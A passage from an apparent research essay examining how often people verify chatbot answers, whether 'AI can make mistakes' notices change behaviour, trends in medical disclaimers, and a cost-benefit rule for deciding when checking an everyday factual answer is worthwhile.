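Opening ordinary web pages made no measurable difference to accuracy. Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues suggest it as an efficient way to check, but their more detailed analysis weakens that suggestion. People who generally consulted other AI tools did better than people who did not, but individuals did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. If the other tools had been correcting mistakes, accuracy should have risen on those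 questions. The people who used several tools may have done better because they differed from the rest in some way the researchers did not measure.

The link with accuracy also appeared only when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, neither other AI tools nor ordinary web pages significantly improved people's answers. A second AI tool may therefore have reassured people about a right answer and kept them from changing it to a wrong one, but there is little sign that it exposed wrong answers. That would be expected if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

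Web search did poorly largely because of the questions. The researchers wrote most of them to exploit conflicts between sources, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which South American country had the most plant diversity after Brazil. The chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer. A participant who searched could easily find a page that confirmed the mistake. In the checking rule, *s*, the chance that a check corrects a harmful error, was therefore low. It would be much higher for a baggage limit that the airline publishes on its own website.

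Participants also decided when to search. If they opened more pages for questions they found difficult, that would hide some of the benefit of searching. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on medical questions (Kim et al., 2024) in which web search did improve accuracy, although people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

Participants who were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, even though they checked no more often. They may have been better at judging what they read. Suspicion helped less, because participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected right answers as well as wrong ones. The friendly chatbot roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, but it did not significantly affect accuracy.

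### Why people probably check less in ordinary life

Users have far more reason to check a chatbot that is wrong half the time than a normal one. Yazan and colleagues planned to use real questions that chatbots had answered incorrectly, but current models got most of them right, so the researchers had to write harder ones. The search button on every page also served as a reminder to check.

The results left out some of the least careful participants. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished the survey in under five minutes, which they took as a lack of effort. But people who don't check answers in ordinary life also read them, accept them and move on. Most people who began the survey also left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort. On the other hand, some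 participants may have searched in a different browser to avoid the tracking, which would make the recorded rate of checking too low.

Participants had little financial reason to check the chatbot's answers. They earned £12.50 an hour plus ten pence a question. Because the chatbot was wrong half the time, even a check that always found the mistake would have been worth at most five pence on average, which is about 14 seconds' pay at the hourly rate. Searching the web and reading a page usually takes longer than that. The 82 people who did so for every question must have had some other motive, such as curiosity or a wish to do a paid job properly.

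### What a chatbot company can see in its logs

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyses 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude for their own purposes during one week in January 2026. An AI system classified each conversation by whether the user showed any of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying a goal, questioning Claude's reasoning or checking a fact.

In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what the company calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were more likely than in others to state their goal clearly, specify a format and provide examples. But they were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

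Anthropic offers three possible explanations. A polished document may look as if it needs no checking. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout. Or users may test the result outside the chat, for instance by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague. Only the first would be worrying, and one cannot tell from the logs which is correct.

Chat logs don't record most comparisons with independent sources, because users make them in another browser tab, on the phone or in their heads. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, between 76% and 79% of participants sent the chatbot no message on a given question, while most opened another page. A company that saw only the chat would have mistaken many careful users for careless ones. It could also mistake a user who disputes a claim from memory for one who has looked it up.

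Anthropic's sample also included only conversations that went back and forth several times, so it excluded people who asked one question, took the answer and left. The data are therefore useful for comparing different kinds of long conversation, but they are a poor guide to how often people check answers.

### Why surveys disagree

In a survey by Warren and colleagues, 96% of respondents verified chatbot answers at least sometimes, but only 1.4% always did. The survey can therefore support very different claims about how many people check, depending on whether checking means sometimes or always.

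Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from differences in how they count checking. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, more than 1,000 of whom used chatbots. Of those users, 29.9% said they checked answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. F-Secure sells security software to consumers, so it has a commercial interest in public worry about digital risks. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, in which about 84% said they verified AI output. That figure includes anyone who verified at all. The comparable figure for F-Secure's chatbot users is 64.5%, which combines those who checked regularly with those who checked sometimes.

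The rest of the gap may come from the samples. AI companies train their models largely on English and Western material, so users in Kenya and Nigeria may get more answers that are wrong or irrelevant to where they live. Oyemike and colleagues found that 91.5% of respondents who reported unreliable or poorly supported answers verified them, compared with 80.8% of other respondents. People who encounter more errors have more reason to check, although checking also uncovers more errors.

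Two other surveys also leave it unclear how many people check AI answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content, and one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Both results could describe the same population. Someone who checks most AI output but let one email through unchecked might count both as a regular verifier and as a person who relied on AI without checking.

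People may also exaggerate how careful they are. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5% of users said that checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility, so admitting that they didn't check meant admitting to neglecting a duty. Some answers were inconsistent, since 35.5% said they rarely or never checked, but only 30.9% said they had ever relied on an answer without checking it. In Yazan and colleagues' study, 115 participants described checking under certain conditions when asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, but only 54 had opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not others. The two measures need not match exactly, because some participants checked with AI tools, but people still seem to describe their checking as more selective than it is.

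F-Secure also asked what stopped people from checking. The most common reason, given by 37.5%, was having no reliable source to check against, followed by the answer already being good enough, at 34.4%. Only 19.2% said that checking took too long, and 15.4% said they did not know how. F-Secure takes this to mean that effort is not the main obstacle. But people who said they had no reliable source may have meant that they could not find one quickly, which is partly a matter of effort.

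Users in Herley's phishing example could at least read the web addresses, but chatbot users may have no good source to compare an answer with, however much time they are willing to spend. In that case *s* is close to zero, and skipping the check is reasonable even when *c* is small, though relying on the answer may not be.

### Whether skipping a check is a calculation or a bias

Herley's theory implies that people skip checks because the likely benefit is not worth the effort. Many psychologists who study AI suspect a bias instead. They think fluent, confident answers stop people from doubting, so people skip even checks that would be well worth the effort.

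Some users describe something like a calculation about when to trust a chatbot. Ryser and colleagues questioned 187 chatbot users, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, and 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". Another relied heavily on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important questions in an unfamiliar field. The survey questions were open-ended, so more than 11% may do this without having mentioned it. The replies are also self-reports, which may not match what people actually do.

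Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students and found a repeating pattern. A student noticed an error, started checking more or using the chatbot differently, and then found a reason to accept the remaining risk, until another error restarted the process. This resembles a rough calculation that people revise after bad experiences. The students' reasons for accepting the risk may also be excuses, since many felt that they could not give up a tool their colleagues used.

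Other survey answers fit the idea of a bias better. In F-Secure's survey, 47.3% said they did not question an answer further if it sounded right, and most of them gave no other reason, such as a lack of time. Among people who used chatbots for many kinds of task, 41.4% checked rarely or never, compared with 25.8% of those who kept to certain tasks or to simple ones. If people checked according to the stakes, those who kept to simple tasks would have the least need to check. But cautious people may both limit what they ask and check more of the answers. F-Secure states that people check no more carefully when a task is sensitive, but its published figures do not compare the same person's checking on different tasks.

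#### Paying people to be right

Experiments can change the stakes directly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and let people decline to answer. Some participants also had access to answers from a chatbot that the researchers knew was almost always wrong on these questions.

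When no money was at stake, people with the chatbot answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 6% of the questions when they had the chatbot, down from 36% without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the chatbot raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. With these incentives, people who had the chatbot answered five to seven percentage points more of the questions correctly. When they could choose whether to consult it, they did so less often. In one experiment, they consulted it 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. But even with money at stake, they declined to answer at most 8% of the questions, far fewer than people without the chatbot. Marcoccia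 and colleagues conclude that the tendency to defer to AI persists despite small incentives.

Deferring to the chatbot cost participants money. Judging by the averages from the first of these three experiments, those playing for money lost about 1.3 cents a question without the chatbot and about 6.4 cents with it. Yet most of them may have been acting sensibly on a false belief that they were probably right. When the reward and the penalty are equal, it makes sense to answer if you think you are more likely to be right than wrong, and their average confidence was 73.5. The belief was understandable, because the leading chatbots that the researchers tried often got most of these questions right, so people used to such chatbots had little reason to expect a run of mistakes.

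The lower accuracy is harder to dismiss, because some people must have given up correct answers, or answers they could have worked out, for the chatbot's wrong ones. If the chatbot had only filled gaps in their knowledge, they would have got at least as many questions right as people without it.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School call this kind of uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Participants could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. In the first experiment, people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles without a chatbot, 71.0% when ChatGPT was set to be right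 and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Someone applying the checking rule would react the same way, because the money raised *H* and the feedback gave people a better idea of *p*. Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and feedback together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered more.

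Even so, the rewarded group still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Some of these people could not have solved the puzzles anyway, since only 64.2% of the group solved the one puzzle that each participant faced without the chatbot, at a random point in the series. But the group solved only 45.5% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong. Wrong advice therefore led people away from answers they could have reached themselves, even though they had money to gain and received feedback that could have made them wary. This supports the idea of a bias more strongly than the film questions do. However, a few puzzles may not have been enough to overturn months of good experience with ChatGPT, and Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

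#### Habit, and an experiment that could settle the matter

Neither set of experiments measured checking against an independent source. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked elsewhere, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Yazan and colleagues recorded the pages people visited but did not vary the stakes. Most participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions or for none, which looks more like a habit than a separate decision about each question. Habit also mattered more than risk in the bank account experiment by Redmiles and colleagues.

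A habit of not checking can start as a sensible decision, because deciding whether to check each answer takes effort, but it can continue after the conditions that made it sensible have changed. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating what an AI tool produced. When they got stuck, some relied on it even more instead of going back to fix their own understanding.

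To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record which pages people open while independently varying the money at stake, the time a reliable check takes, and the chatbot's error rate. They would tell participants the error rate in advance. If people weigh whether a check is worthwhile, they should check more when the stakes or the error rate rise, and less when a check takes longer. If fluent answers suppress doubt, many people should skip the check even when they know the chatbot is often wrong, a mistake is expensive and a good source is one click away. Researchers could detect habit by changing the conditions halfway through, because people acting from habit would carry on as before for a while.

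The best advice for users may depend on why they don't check answers. People who weigh whether checking is worth the effort will check more if it becomes quicker or if they learn which answers are likely to be wrong, but a general reminder doesn't make checking quicker or identify those answers. People who never feel doubt might respond better to a warning about the particular answer they are reading.

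## What the "can make mistakes" notice changes

The notice is the same for every answer, although a provider could warn users about particular ones. It is useful only if it makes people check more of the answers that need checking or accept fewer wrong ones. Several research teams have tested this by showing a notice to some people and not to others.

### What a notice on every answer can convey

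Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong and the same notice appears under each of them. A user who sees the notice under an answer can conclude that the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, which was equally true before they looked at the notice. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{wrong}) \times P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{notice})} = \frac{1 \times 0.05}{1} = 0.05$$

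A warning helps users pick out wrong answers only if it appears on them more often than on right ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a warning appears on 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It would mark 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. A marked answer would have about a 30% chance of being wrong, and an unmarked one about 1%. A user who checked only the 135 marked answers would check 40 of the 50 wrong ones. If every answer carried the same notice, the user would have to check about 800 answers to find as many.

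A uniform notice can still correct a mistaken belief about *p* in general, such as the belief that chatbots never make mistakes, but few people seem to believe that. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Only 2% said that generative AI never makes mistakes and 18% that it rarely does, while 70% said it does at least sometimes. People who did not use AI were about as aware that it makes mistakes as people who did. Some respondents wanted to know things that the notice leaves out, such as how often AI is wrong, which kinds of answer are more reliable and how to check one quickly.

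If a uniform notice creates doubt, it should make people doubt right and wrong answers alike. An experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025) found roughly that. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures with AI advice. The researchers tried three measures, including a standing disclaimer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the tasks, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the AI. In another experiment in the review, Spearing and colleagues warned people about AI as a source. The warning lowered their general trust in AI, but specific false claims influenced them as much as before.

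More specific information worked better. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. Researchers have also tried marking the doubtful parts of an answer, including in a field experiment at Accenture described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*.

### Whether people check more when they see the notice

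In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) asked 1,417 people in Germany about AI answers to queries on the 2024 European elections. They varied four features of the answers independently: the notice asking users to verify, the cited sources, the truth of the content and the topic. The resulting 108 combinations let them separate each feature's effect on whether participants chose to verify an answer.

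The notice did not make participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer, and neither did citing sources. The truth of the answer and its topic both made a significant difference. Participants were also more likely to choose to check an answer they already doubted. Similarly, 11% of the people who described their habits to Kelley and colleagues said they checked when something looked suspicious. That habit does not protect against plausible mistakes, like those that Yazan and colleagues' participants failed to single out for checking.

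Knor and colleagues measured what people said they would do. Saying in a survey that you would verify an answer takes less effort than opening a web page and reading it, so a notice should change what people say more easily than what they do. Its failure to change even their survey answers is therefore stronger evidence against it than a failure to change their behaviour would be.

Highly credible sources made participants less likely to verify answers, whether or not they trusted those sources. This could be sensible, since an answer based on a good source is more likely to be right. But people often judge a source by its name alone. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who used AI to follow the news. They reported scanning the citations for outlets such as CNN, often without clicking the links, and some called trust "a transitive property" that passed from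 CNN to the chatbot. Yet chatbots sometimes misattribute quotes and invent links. Citations can also help, because they make answers quicker to check. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested OpenAI's wording of the notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read descriptions of three patients and chose between two diagnoses for each. The student then saw feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the other diagnosis. One randomly chosen group saw the notice displayed prominently, and the other group didn't see it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far they followed the advice.

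The trial is a limited test of the notice. The researchers made the cases ambiguous, so a student who accepted ChatGPT's diagnosis was not necessarily wrong. Many students in the group without the warning had probably seen the same sentence often while using ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured the effect of one more reminder, which is what the notice is for most regular users.

### Repetition and reassurance

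Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day has the notice on screen for more than 3,600 answers a year. Most of those answers cause no trouble, and people gradually stop responding to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. Web designers call a version of this banner blindness, in which visitors stop noticing the parts of a page that usually hold ads. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning stayed effective for months, but most users rarely saw one.

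There is little direct evidence of habituation to chatbot notices. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end or nowhere, and asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For passages about AI, they rated its influence at 3.11 out of 5 when it was a banner at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. These ratings are weak support for Todkar's explanation, banner blindness, because people who report moderate influence from a disclaimer they never saw are not giving a reliable account of its influence. The disclaimer's position also had no statistically significant effect overall. A proper test would have to follow people through weeks of ordinary use, which none of these experiments did.

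Todkar also reports that some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. A few comments from a small sample cannot show how common this reaction is, but it is one way a notice could backfire.

Kelley and colleagues advise companies against repeating vague warnings every time someone uses a product, although they think new users may need more reminders. They asked people to highlight helpful and unhelpful phrases in sample notices. "Verify the results" received 4.0 positive marks for every negative one, compared with 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". People who like a phrase may not act on it, however. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which has an interest in notices that do not put users off, but their advice fits the experiments, in which general warnings achieved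 little.

### Why chatbots discourage checking, and what a button can do

The usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group gives a reason why users might ignore even a notice they have read. People who write something themselves alternate between writing and editing, it notes in *AI Chatbots Discourage Error Checking*. A chatbot does the writing almost instantly and leaves the editing to the user. Because its grammar is usually good, editing mostly means checking the facts and the argument, which is difficult and slow. This takes up some of the time users hoped to save. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents explained why they skipped the check: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

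This argument is about professional writing, and it does not show how much people would check without a chatbot. But if it is right, making checks quicker should achieve more than adding another reminder.

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, compared a reminder with a quicker check. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it a question from a prepared list and received false information in reply, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The assistant was highly conversational for some participants and much less so for others.

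People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. The friendly chatbot in Yazan and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. A provider that makes its chatbot more personable may therefore reduce any caution its notice creates. Blanchard and colleagues similarly point out that the company that posts the notice also advertises its product as reliable.

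Participants also received different help with checking. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Before continuing, a second group had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. A third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had neither icon nor button. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of the participants used the check when it was optional. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and they were less likely to accept the false claims. The icon alone, which most resembles the notice in today's chatbots, did not reduce trust.

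If half the people offered the optional button use it and the rest are unaffected, the average benefit of offering it is half the average benefit to those who use it. The benefit to users is hard to measure from the people who chose to click, because some of them may have already doubted the answer and would have rejected it anyway. The group that had to click avoids this problem, since both sceptical and trusting people clicked. To measure the effect of offering the button, a study would compare everyone who was offered it, including those who ignored it, with everyone who wasn't offered it.

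More than half of the participants with the optional button skipped a check that took one click. They had picked a question from a list for a study, so they had little reason to care about the answer. People worried about their own health might click more often. Because every answer in the experiment was false, a button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful. The results therefore do not show whether the button would help people trust right answers as well as reject wrong ones.

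### Disclaimers in medical answers

Chatbots can also include a warning in the answer itself, but in medicine one kind of warning has become much rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions of the sort that patients type into search engines, asking each question three times. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

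OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, so the starting figure is weak evidence about the industry. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's own models, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The figures for medical images are less clear. Sharma and colleagues give an average of 1.05% for 2025, yet they report that Gemini 2.0 Flash alone included a disclaimer with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image.

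The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, which remained very common even as models largely stopped warning that they were not qualified to give medical advice. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) examined 908 answers that four models gave in July 2025 to real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms. In 97% of them, the model indicated that the patient should see a medical professional. GPT-4o rated all the answers, including its own. Its ratings agreed only moderately to substantially with those of doctors who rated a sample, but 97% is high enough to leave little doubt about the general pattern.

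The second kind of statement is probably more useful to the patient, because it names someone who can check the answer. It can also vary with the danger. Nearly all the answers included some kind of referral, but all four models gave more urgent referrals for more urgent symptoms, so the strength of the referral was still informative. Three of the models mostly gave an explicit referral even when a doctor and a psychologist had judged that online advice would be enough at first. Patients who followed all of this advice would make many unnecessary appointments.

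The old disclaimers had matched the danger less well. Across the models Sharma and colleagues tested, 12.6% of answers about mental health had a disclaimer, compared with 4.8% for emergencies and 2.5% for drug safety and interactions. With images, however, models gave more disclaimers in high-risk cases than in low-risk ones. Models that diagnosed images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues see this as a danger, since an accurate model can still be wrong and may seem more authoritative without a disclaimer. The checking rule partly supports giving fewer warnings as *p* falls, but *H* can remain very large in medicine.

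These counts cover only the text of the answers, because the researchers used the models through a programming interface (API), which does not display the notice shown in a chatbot's window. The position of a standing notice can matter too. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, people who searched Google for medical advice saw no disclaimer when the AI summary first appeared. They saw one only if they clicked "Show more", and then it was below the additional text, in smaller and lighter type.

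### The case for keeping the notice

The notice takes a second or two to read, and no time for people who have stopped seeing it. By Herley's condition, something that takes so little time is worth having even if it very rarely prevents harm. The experiments cannot rule out a benefit that small. A trial of 186 students could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points, which would be more than enough to justify one line of small type. This supports displaying the notice but not following it literally, since checking every answer would take far longer than reading the sentence.

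New users have the most to learn from the notice. In May 2025, 11% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents were unfamiliar with generative AI. The others may know that it makes mistakes partly because they have read such notices for years, although news reports and their own experience could explain this equally well. None of the experiments was designed around first-time chatbot users, so this part of the case is plausible but untested.

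Supporters also hope the notice will prompt people to check answers when a mistake would be serious. MIT News reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, a professor at MIT, told the Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and lead people to think more critically about medical information. The results so far are discouraging. The medical students followed ChatGPT's advice about as much with the notice as without it, and the icon did not reduce trust in false health claims. But no real patient depended on the decisions in either study. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people examined answers on riskier and safer subjects. Knor and colleagues varied the topic only within politics, and its personal relevance to participants had no consistent effect on whether they chose to verify.

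Providers may also want to keep the notice because they can point to it if a user sues. It would probably be more informative to users if it appeared less often. A provider could show it throughout a new user's first few conversations, and after that only on answers about matters such as drug doses or legal deadlines. Experienced users would then have some reason to pay attention when it reappeared.

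## The cost and benefit of checking an everyday factual answer

Before buying headphones, a shopper asks a chatbot whether the shop will take them back once the box is open, and the chatbot says it will, for 30 days. Whether the shopper should check this depends on how long the check takes, how often such answers are wrong, and how much the shopper would lose if this one is wrong. Researchers have measured checking times and error rates for similar questions but have hardly measured the losses.

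### How long a check takes

Nobody seems to have timed ordinary people looking up a return policy. In the nearest measurement, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people an article about a dataset and a browser extension for checking the article's claims. The extension offered two AI tools, a table of the data and a chart builder. Sessions lasted 24.3 minutes on average, and participants reached six verdicts, or about one every four minutes. Reading the article and explaining their thoughts aloud slowed them down, but they already had the data, while someone checking a chatbot's answer must first find a source.

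Just reading an answer critically can take a minute. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to judge whether each AI answer to a maths or reading problem was right, without searching. They took 62 seconds on average, or 47 seconds when the answer highlighted the facts it relied on. The highlights also made them more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. People checked AI answers faster with an AI-written explanation than with the whole source document, but they relied on the answers more and missed more of the wrong ones. Short passages retrieved from the document also saved time, with less of this over-reliance. In the checking rule, a tool that cuts *c* by a quarter doesn't help if it also cuts *s* by a quarter.

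Software can do all the checking for the user. *Verify as You Go* (2026) presents a browser extension that checks a claim in 8 to 17 seconds by searching the web and using a language model to judge it. The user can keep browsing in the meantime. Using such a tool is much like asking a second chatbot, though, so its mistakes may overlap with those of the first.

Three minutes is therefore a reasonable guess for how long a person takes to find a page, read it and compare it with the answer. A well-organised official page might take one minute, and conflicting pages could take far longer.

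### How often everyday answers are wrong

Questions about how to vote resemble questions about return policies, because both ask for a rule that some organisation has published. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports tests of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries, before the US midterm elections. The researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to reflect what voters really type. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting procedures were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or trying to vote on the wrong day. Across all the election questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

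Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). American voting rules are also a hard case because they differ between states and change between elections.

Chatbots made similar mistakes on British questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but some presented old rules or figures as current, or rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. A shopper could easily get the same kinds of wrong answer, such as last year's policy or the policy of the chain's branches in another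 country.

The leading models look better on the newest general test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

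The single-try figure is more relevant to a user with one question. The lower figure matters to someone who has received good answers to several questions of the same kind and concluded that the next one needs no check. Neither figure measures how often models err in everyday use. The test is harder than normal use because it consists of questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a question about a return policy does not. The models also worked without external tools such as web search.

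Other recent figures are much worse. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed 57% of the financial questions in one test. *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (The News International, 2026) reports that 86% of 220 shopping questions produced a "repeatable factual conflict" when researchers put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. A conflict only means that the chatbots disagreed, so one persistently wrong chatbot could cause it while the others were right. Product.ai, the company behind the study, is in the business of checking product claims, so it benefits if shoppers distrust chatbots. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that a year earlier the BBC had found significant errors in more than half of chatbot answers about the news. Only about a fifth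 of the answers, however, introduced factual mistakes such as wrong dates or numbers.

Published error rates range from about 2% to more than half, depending on the questions and on what counts as an error. The shopper can't tell from any of them how likely this answer about headphones is to be wrong in a way that would cost money.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a check takes three minutes, the answer has a 2% chance of containing a harmful error, and the check has a 70% chance of correcting such an error. The last figure is roughly in line with *CANDY* (2025), in which people who judged Chinese claims with the help of a web search were right between 69% and 86% of the time, depending mainly on their education. That range covers true and false claims together, so it is only a loose guide to how many errors people would catch. By the checking rule,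 the check is worth making when

$$H > \frac{c}{p \times s} = \frac{3}{0.02 \times 0.7} \approx 214 \text{ minutes}$$

Checking would be worth the time only if a wrong answer wasted more than three and a half hours of the shopper's time. If the chance of a harmful error were 10%, the loss would only have to exceed about 43 minutes.

For a shopper who values an hour at $20, these thresholds are about $71 and $14, so someone buying $40 headphones should check the answer only at the higher error rate. The loss from a wrong answer is smaller than the price, because a shopper who can't return the headphones still has them and may be able to sell them. A check before the purchase can prevent a bad decision, but a check afterwards may only save a wasted trip to the shop.

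The choice of source changes the result as much as the error rate does. If the shopper can find the shop's own policy page in one minute, and reading it would correct 95% of harmful errors, the threshold at a 2% error rate falls from 214 minutes to about 53. But a shopper who can find the page that quickly could have skipped the chatbot. For questions with one obvious official source, checking uses up most of the time the chatbot saved. The chatbot is more useful when the user doesn't know where to look, or when its link leads straight to the right page.

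Checking an answer about a travel rule can be worthwhile even when errors are very rare. Many countries turn away visitors whose passports will expire within a few months, and a traveller with the wrong information may lose a flight and a hotel booking. If only one answer in 200 contained a harmful error, a three-minute check would be worthwhile when the possible loss exceeded 14 hours, or $286 at the same hourly value.

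### Checks that make the answer worse

So far the example has left out false corrections, which a user might make after reading an old forum post or the policy of a different shop. Let *f* be the chance that a check turns a right answer wrong, and suppose that this costs as much as an original error would have done. The condition becomes

$$H > \frac{c}{p \times s - (1 - p) \times f}$$

If checks spoil 1% of right answers, the denominator in the 2% case falls from 0.014 to 0.0042, so the loss must exceed about 714 minutes (nearly 12 hours) instead of 214 minutes. The effect is large here because the chatbot is nearly always right, and it would be small if the chatbot were often wrong.

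| Chance of a harmful error | Loss needed if checks spoil no right answers | Loss needed if checks spoil 1% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 minutes | 49 minutes |
| 5% | 86 minutes | 118 minutes |
| 2% | 214 minutes | 714 minutes |
| 1% | 429 minutes | no loss is large enough |

At a 10% error rate, 89 of every 100 answers that a check changes would change for the better. That number falls to 59 at a 2% error rate and 41 at 1%. At 1%, the check makes more answers worse than better, so it would do harm even if it took no time. With these numbers, that happens whenever the chance of a harmful error is below about 1.4%.

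Checking against a mediocre source therefore becomes less worthwhile as models improve. A page of average quality can usefully correct a chatbot that is wrong one time in five. If the chatbot is wrong only one time in a hundred, a disagreement is more likely to mean that the page is wrong or that the user has misread it. A chatbot with web search may also have already read the same page and several better ones. Its remaining mistakes are probably concentrated where the web itself is misleading, so *s* may fall along with *p*. Checking the shop's own policy page mostly avoids this problem because the shop decides what the policy is, although the user can still misread the page or the shop may have failed to update it.

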